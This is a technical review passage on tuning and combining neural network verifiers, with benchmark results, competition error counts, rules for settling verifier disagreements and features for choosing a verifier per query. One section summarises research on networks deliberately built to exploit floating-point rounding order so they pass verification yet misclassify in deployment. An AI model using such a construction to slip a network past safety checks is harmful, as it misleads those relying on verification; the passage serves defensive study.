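The scoring rule in step 4 doesn't count the extra core that each new member occupies in a parallel run. König kept the total CPU budget fixed at 38,400 seconds, so a single run on one core got all of it and four members got 9,600 seconds each. Four members use less CPU time than one default run only on queries where the fastest member is more than four times as fast as the default.

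The searches were short relative to how long these problems take to solve. The workshop paper gives a limit of 9,600 seconds per solver run, so a 24-hour search on one core can fit only nine runs that time out.

### Results on MIPVerify and Venus

König used three benchmarks. SDPdMLPA is an MNIST classifier trained to be robust, which he chose because it seemed the hardest to verify of the networks in MIPVerify's original study. mnistnet is the MNIST classifier that Venus's developers had used. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on horizontal manoeuvres. König does not state the perturbation size ε for the MNIST queries, which strongly affects their difficulty.

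PAR10 in the table is in CPU seconds, summed over all cores in use. It covers only queries that at least one of the compared approaches solved. All MIPVerify runs had a budget of 38,400 CPU seconds per query, and all Venus runs had 14,400. Every portfolio member ran on one core.

| Verifier and benchmark | Default: cores | Timeouts | PAR10 | Portfolio: members | Timeouts | PAR10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
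| MIPVerify, SDPdMLPA | 32 | 21.29% | 39,772 | 4 | 14.96% | 8,478 | 4.7 |
| | 4 | 17.74% | 22,065 | | | | 2.6 |
| | 1 | 17.66% | 20,117 | | | | 2.4 |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 1 | 1.57% | 2,969 | 2 | 1.38% | 1,844 | 1.6 |
| Venus, SDPdMLPA | 1 | 9.76% | 6,534 | 2 | 6.10% | 636 | 10.3 |
| Venus, mnistnet | 2 | 1.63% | 1,975 | 2 | 0.58% | 272 | 7.3 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 2 | 1.75% | 1,314 | 2 | 1.17% | 443 | 3.0 |

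The first three rows show the 2021 result, which the thesis repeats unchanged. With default Gurobi on one core, MIPVerify proved that at most 27.58% of the images had a misclassified neighbour inside the box. The portfolio's extra answers lowered that bound to 23.86%.

MIPVerify has no ACAS Xu row because its default configuration timed out on more than 80% of those queries. The configurations SMAC tried also timed out on them, so they all got the same score and SMAC couldn't tell which were better. König accepts this as a limit of the method, which can make a verifier faster on networks it can already handle but can't make it able to handle much larger ones.

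### How much of the gain is just parallel running?

The headline 4.7-fold gain compares a four-core portfolio with default Gurobi on 32 cores, the setup closest to how MIPVerify's developers had run it. This is the weakest of the three baselines because Gurobi uses many cores inefficiently on these queries, and its score in CPU seconds was twice as high with 32 cores as with one. The gain is 2.6-fold against default Gurobi on four cores and 2.4-fold against it on one core. About half of the headline gain therefore comes from no longer using 32 cores, which a user could achieve by changing one setting.

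Timeouts account for most of the rest. Of the 8,646 SDPdMLPA queries that any approach solved, the one-core default timed out on 412 and the portfolio on 142. Counted at 384,000 seconds each, those timeouts contribute about 18,300 of the default's 20,117 seconds per query and about 6,300 of the portfolio's 8,478. The remainder is roughly 1,800 seconds per query for the default and 2,200 for the portfolio, so the portfolio used no less computing than default Gurobi on one core for the queries it could answer. It did better because it answered 270 more queries and because a user with four cores waits for only about a quarter of those 2,200 seconds.

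The portfolio solved 378 queries on which the one-core default timed out, and the default solved 108 on which the portfolio timed out, for a net gain of 270. Some of those 108 probably needed more than the 9,600 seconds that each portfolio member had.

Venus gained more, and not only by avoiding timeouts. On mnistnet, the default timed out on 115 queries that the portfolio solved, and the portfolio timed out on 10 that the default solved. With the penalties removed in the same way, the default used about 310 CPU seconds per query and the portfolio about 130. Both had the same number of cores, so parallel running alone can't explain the difference. The figure of 10.3 on SDPdMLPA compares two cores with one, but CPU time already counts the extra core. König also found that Venus used about the same CPU time on ACAS Xu with one, two or four workers.

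Tuning may not explain all of the gain, because the Venus baselines used the verifier's own cuts and the portfolios did not. König reports no run with those cuts off and Gurobi on its defaults, so part of the gain could come from replacing Venus's cuts with Gurobi's.

The ratio of 3.0 on ACAS Xu comes almost entirely from one query, which the portfolio solved and the default timed out on. A timeout there counts as 144,000 CPU seconds. Spread over about 170 queries, this accounts for around 850 of the 871 seconds separating the two averages.

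König's experiments also lack a comparison with four copies of default Gurobi run with different random seeds. Several copies of the same solver can beat one copy if their running times vary enough by chance, as Gomes and Selman found on Latin squares. The comparison would have shown how much of the portfolio's gain came from tuning and how much from this random variation.

### nnenum: tuned portfolios that did worse

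A second attempt, with a different verifier, failed. *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification* (Cotino, 2025), a bachelor's thesis also from Leiden, used nnenum, which runs on CPUs and is particularly good at ReLU networks. Cotino built the portfolios with Auto-Verify, a Python package that installs and runs several verifiers and tunes them with Hydra and SMAC.

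Auto-Verify appeared to tune configurations correctly, but a bug kept it from passing them to the verifiers, so every portfolio member ran with default settings. Cotino noticed because the tuned α,β-CROWN took almost exactly as long as the untuned one on query after query. Adding one line of code fixed the bug. Results for tuned portfolios from Auto-Verify before the fix may describe the default settings instead.

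With the bug fixed, he built portfolios of one, two and three nnenum configurations, using between 8 and 512 MNIST queries for training. Each had 24 hours of tuning on a 32-core machine. He then compared them with default nnenum by wall-clock time:

| Setup | Mean time (s) | Timeouts | PAR10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default nnenum | 47 | 143 | 339 |
| Best single tuned configuration (128 training queries) | 51 | 161 | 356 |
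| Best portfolio of two (256 training queries) | 65 | 276 | 346 |
| Best portfolio of three (16 training queries) | 78 | 320 | 496 |

Every portfolio he built did worse than the default, and the worst had a PAR10 of 624. Training on a single network structure instead of three didn't help either.

These results are weak evidence on whether nnenum has useful complementary configurations, because the tuning appears to have gone wrong. Even a single tuned configuration was slower than the default on the queries used to tune it. A working configurator can always fall back on the default, so it should rarely do clearly worse than the default on its training queries. Cotino suspects another bug, or another fault in how Auto-Verify tunes and runs its portfolios, and suggests looking first at Auto-Verify's version of Hydra and at how Auto-Verify divides the cores.

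His results also hint that the second configuration was not running on half the cores. For 16, 32 and 64 training queries, the portfolios of one and of two configurations have identical mean times, timeout counts and PAR10 scores. If a second configuration had been using half the cores, the times should have differed at least slightly.

The tuning budget may also have been too small. At 47 seconds per query, one pass of default nnenum over 512 queries takes 6.7 hours, so 24 hours would cover fewer than four full passes. SMAC can save time by rejecting poor candidates after a few queries. However, the portfolios tuned on 16 queries also did badly, even though their budget was ample.

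### Configuring α,β-CROWN

MIPVerify and Venus depend on a general-purpose solver with dozens of documented parameters. Today's leading verifiers work differently. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, and tightens its bounds by gradient ascent. The settings that matter therefore control how much computation to spend on each bound and how to split the problem.

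The number of gradient ascent steps is one setting that can vary between configurations. Bound propagation keeps an unstable neuron's output between two lines, and the lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1 as long as it passes through the origin. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound on the margin. More steps give a tighter bound, so branch and bound needs fewer cases, but each case takes longer. Suppose a query needs 1,000 cases with 20 steps per case and 3,000 cases with 5 steps. The first setting takes 20,000 steps in total and the second takes 15,000, so 5 steps per case is faster. If another query still needs 1,000 cases with 20 steps but 10,000 with 5, then 20 steps per case is faster. The best number of steps therefore depends on the query, as does the best choice of which neuron to split.

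Competition teams usually set such parameters by hand. Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos automated this in "Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN", a paper for the 2026 International Symposium on AI Verification. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the work as a search for well-performing configurations of the verifier but gives no figure for the gain. To show a competition team that it had done better than an expert, the search would have to beat the settings that the developers chose for a particular benchmark, which is harder than beating one set of general defaults.

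α,β-CROWN configurations are harder to run in parallel than Gurobi ones. König could give each portfolio member its own CPU core. A single copy of α,β-CROWN already keeps a GPU busy by bounding many cases at once, so each member would need its own GPU. A user with one GPU would more likely tune one configuration for each family of queries.

### What the search costs, and when it pays

König's configuration procedure took 192 hours (four rounds of two 24-hour runs), plus validation time. The workshop paper describes only four SMAC runs, or 96 hours, for the same MIPVerify portfolio.

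His counts allow a rough estimate of how many queries it takes for the portfolio to save as much CPU time as its configuration used. The estimate counts each timeout as the 38,400 CPU seconds it actually used, without the penalty. On that basis, default Gurobi on one core used about 3,650 CPU seconds per solvable SDPdMLPA query, and the portfolio about 2,800. Averaged over all 10,000 queries, including those that nobody solved, the portfolio saves about 730 CPU seconds per query. If each SMAC run kept one core busy, 192 hours of configuration is 691,200 CPU seconds, which the portfolio would save over about 950 queries. With 96 hours, it would take about 470 queries. For Venus on mnistnet, the saving per query is smaller, and it would take about 2,100 queries.

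That is little compute for someone who wants to check all 10,000 test images of one network. For ACAS Xu, the portfolio saved about 5 CPU hours over the whole benchmark, but the search took 192. The one extra query it solved could still justify the search if that property matters for safety, though a longer run on that query alone might have taken less compute.

Lowering the time limit per run from 1,000 to 100 seconds raises the number of timed-out runs that fit in a 24-hour search from 86 to 864. Kaulen's group tested a lower limit in a related setting, using α,β-CROWN to compare methods for training robust networks. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on one CIFAR-10 benchmark reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for one training method and from 1,585 to 227 for another, without changing the outcome of the comparison. A lower limit is riskier when comparing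 verifier configurations, because the one that does best within 100 seconds may be faster on easy queries but worse on hard ones.

Configurators can also choose their training queries more carefully. They typically compare two candidates on randomly drawn queries, many of which barely distinguish the candidates because both solve the query in a second or both time out. Anastacio, Matricon and Hoos, in *Instance Selection Methods in Automated Algorithm Configuration*, select informative queries and report comparisons 5 to 3,000 times faster than with random sampling. These speedups apply to single comparisons, so a whole search would gain less, and the work is not specific to verifiers. But it addresses the problem König ran into, where a handful of timeouts could use up an entire day.

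### Does a tuned portfolio work on a new network?

König tested his MNIST portfolios on images that were not used for tuning, but he built separate portfolios for SDPdMLPA and mnistnet and didn't test either one on the other network. His reported percentages correspond to counts out of all 10,000 test images, so they seem to include the 184 used for tuning, which can't change the results much. Someone who retrains a network every week would need to know whether last week's portfolio still works, since otherwise they would have to repeat the search each time.

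The ACAS Xu results come closest to showing whether a portfolio helps on networks that weren't used to build it. König tuned on 10 queries and validated on 10 more, so at least 25 of the 45 networks were not used. The portfolio did no harm on these networks overall, but it showed little benefit, solving one extra query and saving a few CPU hours. The networks also all do the same job, which makes transfer easier than between unrelated networks.

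With a small training set, the search can also find settings that suit the training queries only by luck. The programme of COSEAL (2026), a workshop on algorithm selection and configuration, includes a study by Sietse Schröder and others of this effect in tuning machine-learning models, where validation scores keep improving while performance on new data gets worse. They found that countermeasures help most when data are scarce and can hurt when the effect is weak. Their study tuned learning methods rather than verifiers, but 92 training queries, or 10, is also scarce data.

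Kaulen and colleagues tuned robust training methods for CIFAR-10 twice, once on the test images and once on separate validation images. Tuning on the test images gave better results every time, so those results overestimated performance on new data. A configuration study that tunes a verifier on a public benchmark and reports its gain on the same queries would have the same flaw. Reusing the queries is tempting with competition benchmarks because many contain only a few hundred queries on a handful of networks, and holding out whole networks for testing uses up much of the set.

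## How are different verifiers run side by side, and what if they disagree?

A portfolio can also combine verifiers from different research groups. One verifier might bound the network's output on a GPU while another tracks star sets on a CPU, a difference that tuning a single program can't produce. Such a portfolio is harder to run because the programs need different libraries and support different kinds of network. They also have different bugs, so two of them may give opposite answers to the same query.

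### Starting several programs on one query

Two shared file formats make it practical to run verifiers side by side. ONNX describes the network as a graph of standard operations, and VNN-LIB describes the property. Every verifier in the portfolio gets the same two files and the same time limit. Until recently, a file that one verifier accepted could fail in another. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0 comes with a formal grammar and parsers for several programming languages. In the 2026 competition, verifiers still fell back on the old version for constructs they didn't support.

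The formats don't cover how to start a verifier or read its output, so Spek (2023), in *Auto-Verify*, wrote wrappers for α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and Oval-BaB. The nnenum experiments in the previous section used the resulting Python package. α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval-BaB use branch and bound and can run on a GPU. All four verifiers were open source, supported both formats, had many parameters to tune and had done well in VNN-COMP 2022. An older framework, DNNV, also gave several verifiers a common interface, but it lacked the recent GPU verifiers and didn't let users change the verifiers' parameters.

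Auto-Verify handles a query in five steps:

1. *Command.* The wrapper turns the network, the property, the time limit and the chosen configuration into the command line that its verifier expects.
2. *Environment.* Auto-Verify activates that verifier's own software environment, so two members can depend on incompatible versions of the same library.
3. *Start.* All members start together, each on CPU cores and, if it needs one, a GPU that no other member uses.
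4. *Reading.* The wrapper translates each verifier's output into "sat", "unsat", "timeout" or "error".
5. *Stopping.* After the first "sat" or "unsat", Auto-Verify stops the other members and moves to the next query. If no member answers in time, the query counts as a timeout.

A verifier can instead split one query into parts that run on separate cores, as Venus can, but it then has to wait for every part to finish before it can answer unsat.

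### Sharing cores and GPUs

Auto-Verify divides the CPU cores equally, so on Spek's 32-core machine three members get ten or eleven cores each. A verifier that does most of its work on a GPU slows down little, while one that spreads its search perfectly over 32 cores would take about three times as long. Spek describes limits on cores and GPUs only, so the members still compete for main memory.

GPUs are harder to divide. Auto-Verify gives every GPU verifier a whole GPU, so a portfolio can't contain more of them than the machine has GPUs, and Spek's results don't show what happens when two verifiers share one. Memory is the likely obstacle. Large networks quickly filled the 11 GB on Spek's GPUs even when a verifier processed few cases at a time. Two verifiers on one GPU would each have to work in smaller batches and would get only part of the GPU's computing time. Agate, a new entrant in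 VNN-COMP 2026, ran an attack and a branch-and-bound search at the same time within one program, both on the GPU except for very small networks. Its developer reduced the batch size for benchmarks with large networks.

Ten of the 13 entrants in 2026 chose a machine with a single 24 GB GPU, where the easiest pairing is one GPU verifier with one CPU verifier. Spek has one result for such a pair, Oval-BaB and nnenum on 2,500 MNIST queries. Oval-BaB alone left 1,199 queries unsolved, nnenum alone left 141, and the two together left 104.

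Whether sharing pays depends on how much it slows each member. If member $i$ needs $t_i$ seconds with the whole machine and runs $s_i$ times slower in the portfolio, the portfolio answers after

$$\min_i\ s_i\,t_i$$

seconds. Suppose A is the best single verifier, the limit is 100 seconds and sharing makes A 1.5 times slower. The portfolio then loses every query for which A alone needs more than 67 seconds, unless another member settles it in time. On the easier queries A's slowdown costs only a few seconds each. If most of a user's queries are easy or hopeless, few fall between 67 and 100 seconds, and even one useful partner can make up for them. If many do, the slowdown can cancel the benefit.

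### Auto-Verify against single verifiers

Spek chose the members using Hydra with the configurator SMAC, as König had. Each round picks a verifier by how much its default configuration would improve the portfolio, and can then tune that verifier's parameters. This order assumes that a verifier that does poorly with default settings won't do well after tuning. Spek built portfolios of untuned and of tuned verifiers, each in 24 hours, and evaluated each on the benchmark it was built for. The portfolio and each single verifier could use the whole machine, including its two GPUs.

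The benchmarks were 2,500 robustness queries on 25 MNIST networks, 3,300 on 33 CIFAR-10 networks, and 32 queries from TLL Verify Bench, whose networks have a structure that makes verification easier. The time limit was 5 minutes per query, or 10 for TLL. The table shows total wall-clock time, counting each unsolved query at the time limit. "Unsolved" includes crashes.

| | MNIST: hours | Unsolved | CIFAR-10: hours | Unsolved | TLL: hours | Unsolved |
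|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 15.3 | 99 | 46.7 | 482 | 1.73 | 10 |
| nnenum | 16.6 | 141 | 226.4 | 2,701 | 1.90 | 11 |
| Oval-BaB | 102.6 | 1,199 | 175.4 | 2,072 | 1.91 | 11 |
| VeriNet | 40.6 | 370 | 109.7 | 1,237 | 3.53 | 15 |
| Untuned portfolio | 10.3 | 92 | 42.5 | 430 | 1.72 | 10 |

The untuned portfolios each consisted of α,β-CROWN, nnenum and Oval-BaB. They were 1.5 times as fast as the best single verifier on MNIST and 1.1 times as fast on CIFAR-10, and they saved 25 seconds on TLL.

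The MNIST gain came almost entirely from speed, since the portfolio solved only seven more queries than α,β-CROWN. The average time per solved query fell from 10.6 seconds to 3.9. PAR10, which gives more weight to timeouts, improved much less than total time did, from 129 to 114 seconds. nnenum was the fastest member on 90% of the solved queries and α,β-CROWN on fewer than 1%. Start-up time probably accounts for part of that difference. In 2026, on other hardware, Ladner and colleagues measured it at 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 5.6 for α,β-CROWN. A user could save some of that time without a portfolio by keeping one verifier loaded between queries, a batch mode that the competition's organisers list among their ideas for future years.

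On CIFAR-10 the portfolio averaged 8.3 seconds per solved query, against 8.4 for α,β-CROWN, and solved 52 more queries. Its median time was slightly longer, 8.1 seconds against 7.6, probably because the verifiers shared a machine. nnenum crashed on 82% of the queries, which accounts for nearly all of its 2,701 failures, yet it was the fastest member on roughly 560 of the 600 or so that it could solve. A verifier that does poorly on average can therefore be a good portfolio member if its failures don't delay the others.

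Hydra never chose VeriNet, and Spek concluded that the other three verifiers mostly outperformed it. The hardware may also have been a reason, since the machine could accommodate only two verifiers that needed a GPU and no portfolio included more than that.

The tuned portfolios did worse than the untuned ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the tuned portfolio left 808 queries unsolved. Its two α,β-CROWN configurations were fastest on 49% and 47% of the solved queries. Two identical copies would split the queries in about that way, which fits the bug that Cotino later found, where portfolio members ran with default settings. The bug can't easily explain the 808 failures, however, since default α,β-CROWN alone left only 482 queries unsolved. Some tuned settings may have caused crashes. When Spek tried random α,β-CROWN settings on random MNIST queries, 30% of the runs ended in an error.

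Cotino also suggested two reasons why Auto-Verify gains less than König's portfolios did. The separate software environments may take resources away from the verifiers, and an equal split of the cores may suit none of them. He tested neither explanation and wrote that nobody had yet explored better ways to divide the resources.

### When one member is wrong

Auto-Verify takes the first "sat" or "unsat" as final, and Spek describes no step that checks it. Suppose the frog query from the beginning has a counterexample that is hard to find. A sound verifier would find it after 40 seconds, but another member has a bug and reports "unsat" after 3. The portfolio then reports that the network is robust and stops the sound verifier before it finds the counterexample. A false "unsat" makes the portfolio wrong only if it arrives first, which is most likely when the counterexample is hard to find.

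The next table lists verifiers' correct answers and errors on the 3,373 queries in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. An error is either a wrong verdict or a "sat" without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Correct | Errors | Benchmarks with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on many others |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
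| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Dist Shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had no errors. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers wrote it with an AI coding assistant.

With 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one, an uncertain answer raises a team's expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers on safeNLP, a sentence classification benchmark, but 86 errors brought its points there to −3,270. The competition counts a negative benchmark total as zero, so a tool can lose at most the points it would have earned on that benchmark. NeuralSAT still finished fourth, and it would have finished third if it had given no answer in place of its 94 errors in total.

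A user's own queries have no such floor. Errors also cluster by benchmark, so an average error rate is misleading. About 4% of nnenum's answers over the whole main track were errors, but 54 of its 58 errors came from one benchmark, and it had none on several others.

For a portfolio, a false unsat is more serious than an invalid counterexample, because running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is valid. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so this check would probably have caught most of the 955. The published counts don't separate the two kinds of error, but they limit how many of NeuralSAT's 86 errors could have been on unsat queries. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 safeNLP queries, 662 as sat and 418 as unsat. NeuralSAT got 390 of the 418 unsat queries right, so at most 28 of its errors were on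 unsat queries. At least 58 were on queries that do have a counterexample, where NeuralSAT either reported "unsat" or returned an invalid counterexample.

### How the competition settles a disagreement

When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that answered "sat" to prove its answer with a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the tool that answered "unsat" gets the penalty.

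Rounding makes it harder to define a valid counterexample. In earlier years the organisers allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that widening the conditions changes the query, so a property that holds exactly can fail under the wider conditions. One verifier could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly returned a counterexample that only the tolerance made acceptable.

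In 2026 the organisers dropped the tolerance on inputs. They ignored the output values that a tool reported, ran the network themselves on its submitted input with fixed software versions on a CPU, and compared the result with the property. This leads to three cases:

- The input and the recomputed output both meet the conditions exactly. The answer earns 10 points and refutes any "unsat" from another tool.
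- The input meets the conditions exactly, but the output misses them by up to 0.0001. The answer earns 10 points but can't refute an "unsat".
- Anything else is an error and loses 150 points.

In the frog example, suppose the submitted image is inside the box and the score for "cat" comes out 0.00005 below the score for "frog". The verifier may have calculated a tie, with the gap arising because the additions were done in a different order. The organisers give the verifier the points, and a rival that answered "unsat" keeps its points too. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference run also rounds its numbers and a counterexample very close to the boundary can change category with the software version. A portfolio could use the same three cases, treating a borderline result as "undecided" while the other members continue.

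The rule can only expose a false unsat if some tool finds a counterexample, which is least likely on the hardest queries. On the vision-transformer benchmark, ACT answered "unsat" to all 200 queries, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 123. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. The results contain no evidence that any of the 200 answers is wrong. But the benchmark's designers had removed every image that a strong PGD attack could break, so the lack of counterexamples is only weak evidence that the answers are right, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere. Adding ACT to a portfolio would therefore gain many unconfirmed answers on this benchmark.

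Some benchmarks come with known answers, which can settle disagreements between verifiers. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable Boolean formulas and encoded each as a small network. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, has hidden counterexamples that attacks such as PGD have trouble finding. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD for its sat answers, found none. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 queries, but its only error in the competition was also on this benchmark. NeuralSAT found 13 and made eight errors. PyRAT found only seven but made no errors. It answered "unsat" on 14 other queries and left 39 unanswered.

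"Unsat" means different things for different tools. SobolBox samples the input box, searches around the most promising points, and reports "unsat" if the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV and n2v include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A portfolio should therefore record which member and method produced each verdict, along with the verdict itself.

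### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Even if every verifier in the portfolio is free of bugs, an unsat answer may not hold for the deployed network. Most verifiers model the network in real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision (64-bit) with rounding down. Computed from left to right, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 because the format can't represent $2^{53}+1$, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. The order of operations varies with the hardware and with how the software divides the work among processors, and it may even change from run to run.

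Careful verifiers account for floating-point error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues show that this guarantees correct bounds on the real-number result. It guarantees bounds on the floating-point result only if the verifier also adds the numbers in an order that produces the most extreme value, and the verifier usually doesn't know that order.

They then built networks that exploit the gap. A sum like the one above gives 0 in one environment and 1 in another, so a network can use it to behave differently in each. Such a network can pass verification and then misclassify most inputs in deployment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

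Someone has to build the network deliberately for the attack to work, so it matters most for networks from an untrusted source. In an ordinary network the differences are usually tiny and matter near the boundary between two classes. But Szász and colleagues cite other work showing that even in such a network, changing the order of operations can be enough to produce a misclassified input.

The members of a portfolio can therefore all make the same mistake, since verifiers that analyse the same real-number network can agree on an answer that is wrong for the deployed one. The check on a sat answer should run the counterexample through the deployed implementation on the hardware it will use, because a counterexample that works there is a real failure even if it doesn't hold in exact arithmetic.

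### What protection costs

Checking every counterexample before stopping the other verifiers is the protection that takes the least compute. It requires running the network once, which is quick compared with verifying it. If the counterexample fails, the portfolio discards that answer and the other verifiers keep running.

With that check in place, the portfolio can safely accept sat answers from an unreliable verifier and has to ignore only its unsat answers. Suppose verifiers A, B and C from the earlier example each have their own hardware, and that q1 and q3 are sat while q2 and q4 are unsat. Taking the first answer gives an average of 8.75 seconds per query. If the user distrusts C's unsat answers, the average stays the same, because C is the fastest only on q3, which is sat. If the user instead distrusts B's unsat answers, the portfolio has to wait 50 seconds for C's answer on q2, and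 the average rises to 16.25 seconds.

Excluding an unreliable verifier altogether is simpler but also loses its sat answers. How much this slows the portfolio depends on how often that verifier is the fastest. nnenum had the third-highest number of errors in 2026, and without it Spek's MNIST portfolio would probably lose most of its speed gain. Since its errors were mostly on one benchmark, excluding it only for similar networks would lose less speed. Any such decision also goes out of date. Agate's developer fixed the counterexample bug after the competition, and a new release of a reliable verifier may introduce a bug. Rerunning SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench after each update would take at most 5.3 hours per verifier, the sum of their time limits, but passing them doesn't prove that a verifier is sound.

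Requiring a second opinion makes the portfolio much slower, because after the first unsat answer it must wait for another member to agree. In the example, q2 takes 50 seconds instead of 20. Only A can solve q4, so no other member can confirm its answer. If an unconfirmed answer counts as a timeout, the PAR10 is 264.25, worse than running A alone. If the portfolio instead reports A's answer at the time limit, marked as unconfirmed, it answers all four queries in an average of 39.25 seconds, about 4.5 times as long as without the second opinion.

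Spek's results give a rough idea of how often two verifiers would answer the same query. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN run alone solved 2,401 of the 2,500 queries and nnenum solved 2,359, so at least 2,260 were solved by both. On CIFAR-10, the three members run alone solved 2,818, 1,228 and 599 of 3,300 queries. At most 1,827 queries can therefore have had two or more answers, which would leave over a thousand of the portfolio's 2,870 answers unconfirmed. Fewer would need confirming, since sat answers don't, but Spek doesn't report how many answers were sat.

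Agreement between two verifiers is also weaker evidence when they share code. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library from the α,β-CROWN team. α,β-CROWN uses it too, so a bug in the library could produce the same false unsat in both verifiers. PyRAT has its own zonotope methods, so it would be a more independent check on α,β-CROWN.

A checkable proof would remove the need to trust whichever member answers "unsat". For branch and bound, the proof would have to cover every case the search visited, possibly a million of them, and a separate program would recheck the bound for each one in exact or carefully rounded arithmetic, which is slower than the verifier's own. A portfolio would have to check only the winner's proof, but every member would need to record one, since nobody knows in advance which will finish first. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on producing such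 proofs, one of them from NeuralSAT's developers, but give no figures for the overhead. A proof about the real-number network also wouldn't rule out the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built. To do that, it would have to account for the deployed network's arithmetic, including every order in which the hardware might add the numbers.

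## Can a model predict which method will settle a query fastest?

A selector avoids the wasted runs of a parallel portfolio, but only if it can choose a verifier or configuration within a few seconds. Kareem built a selector for neural network verification in 2023, and it did slightly worse than always running the same configuration. Whether better features would have helped depends on how much there was to gain from choosing per query.

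### What a selector can measure

Some features need almost no computation. The network file lists the layers, neurons and activation functions, and the property file gives the perturbation radius ε. These help to tell one benchmark from another. But someone who checks 10,000 images against one network at one ε gets the same values every time, so a selector with only these features would make the same choice for all 10,000. Features that differ between images cost more:

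| Feature | What it takes to compute | Differs between images on one network? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, neurons, activation functions | Reading the network file | No |
| Perturbation radius ε | Reading the property file | Only if the user varies it |
| Margin on the original image | One run of the network | Yes |
| Lowest margin over sampled images | One run per sample | Yes |
| How the gradient varies over the box | One gradient per sample | Yes |
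| Share of unstable neurons, gap left by cheap bounds | One pass of interval bounds, roughly the cost of two runs | Yes |
| Size and coefficients of the MILP | Building the MILP, which needs bounds on every neuron | Yes |
| MILP size after simplification, first bounds, early solutions | Starting a MILP solver and stopping it early | Yes |

The MILP statistics suit a verifier that builds the MILP anyway. For any other verifier, the selector would have to build it just to choose a method.

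Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, chose five features to describe how hard a query is. They wanted numbers that anyone could compute without looking inside a particular verifier. Write $\mu(x)$ for the margin, the score of the right class minus the highest rival score, so that the network is robust if $\mu$ stays positive over the whole box. The five features are:

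- *Lowest sampled margin*, $\widehat{M}_{\min}$, the smallest $\mu(x_i)$ over images $x_i$ sampled from the box. A small positive value suggests that a counterexample may be close. A negative value means that sampling has already found one.
- *Gap left by cheap bounds*, $(\widehat{M}_{\min}-L)/|\widehat{M}_{\min}|$. Here $L$ is the lower bound on the margin from interval bound propagation (IBP), the crudest form of bound propagation, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. If the lowest sampled margin is 0.5 and IBP guarantees only −4.5, the gap is 10.
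- *Unstable share*, the fraction of neurons that IBP can't show to be stable. For smooth activation functions, a neuron counts if the slope of its function varies by more than a set threshold over its interval, which gives the feature a meaning beyond ReLU networks.
- *Local regions*, the logarithm of the number of different gradients of $\mu$ among the samples, after rounding. A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron changes sign, so each new gradient indicates another linear piece.
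- *Effective gradient dimension*, the average of $\|\nabla\mu\|_1^2/\|\nabla\mu\|_2^2$ over the samples. A gradient of (3, 0, 0, 0) gives 1 and a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 4, so the feature estimates how many inputs the margin depends on.

Troxell and colleagues tried 22 other candidate features and dropped them, mostly because the features tracked running times and timeouts poorly or duplicated one of the five they kept. They dropped the number of parameters because it doesn't distinguish an easy large network from a hard small one, and the average margin because a single low spot can make a query hard even when the average is high. Estimates of how fast the margin can change were too noisy or too loose. The researchers also dropped all products of two features, although they found that some features matter only in combination. For example, the unstable share had little effect on timeouts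 when the effective gradient dimension was small.

The features help explain some timeouts. In MNIST_fc, a set of 90 queries from earlier competitions, the last 16 have an IBP gap of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. In oval21, a set of 30 queries on convolutional networks, at most two of the five verifiers tested could settle any one of queries 10 to 16, and all seven of these queries have an effective gradient dimension above 1,000. Troxell and colleagues don't report how long the features take to compute, which would count toward a selector's running time.

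Predicting that a query is hard is also different from choosing a verifier for it. A feature that predicts every verifier will take about ten times as long is useful for planning but doesn't change the choice. A selector needs features that affect its candidates' running times differently, and Troxell and colleagues did not test whether theirs do.

### Kareem's selector

Kareem started from the portfolio that König built for MIPVerify on the MNIST network SDPdMLPA, which has 784 inputs, 500 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The portfolio consists of Gurobi's default configuration and three tuned ones. Each of the 10,000 MNIST test images gave one query, with ε = 0.1 and a time limit of 9,600 seconds. Kareem took the running times from König's records.

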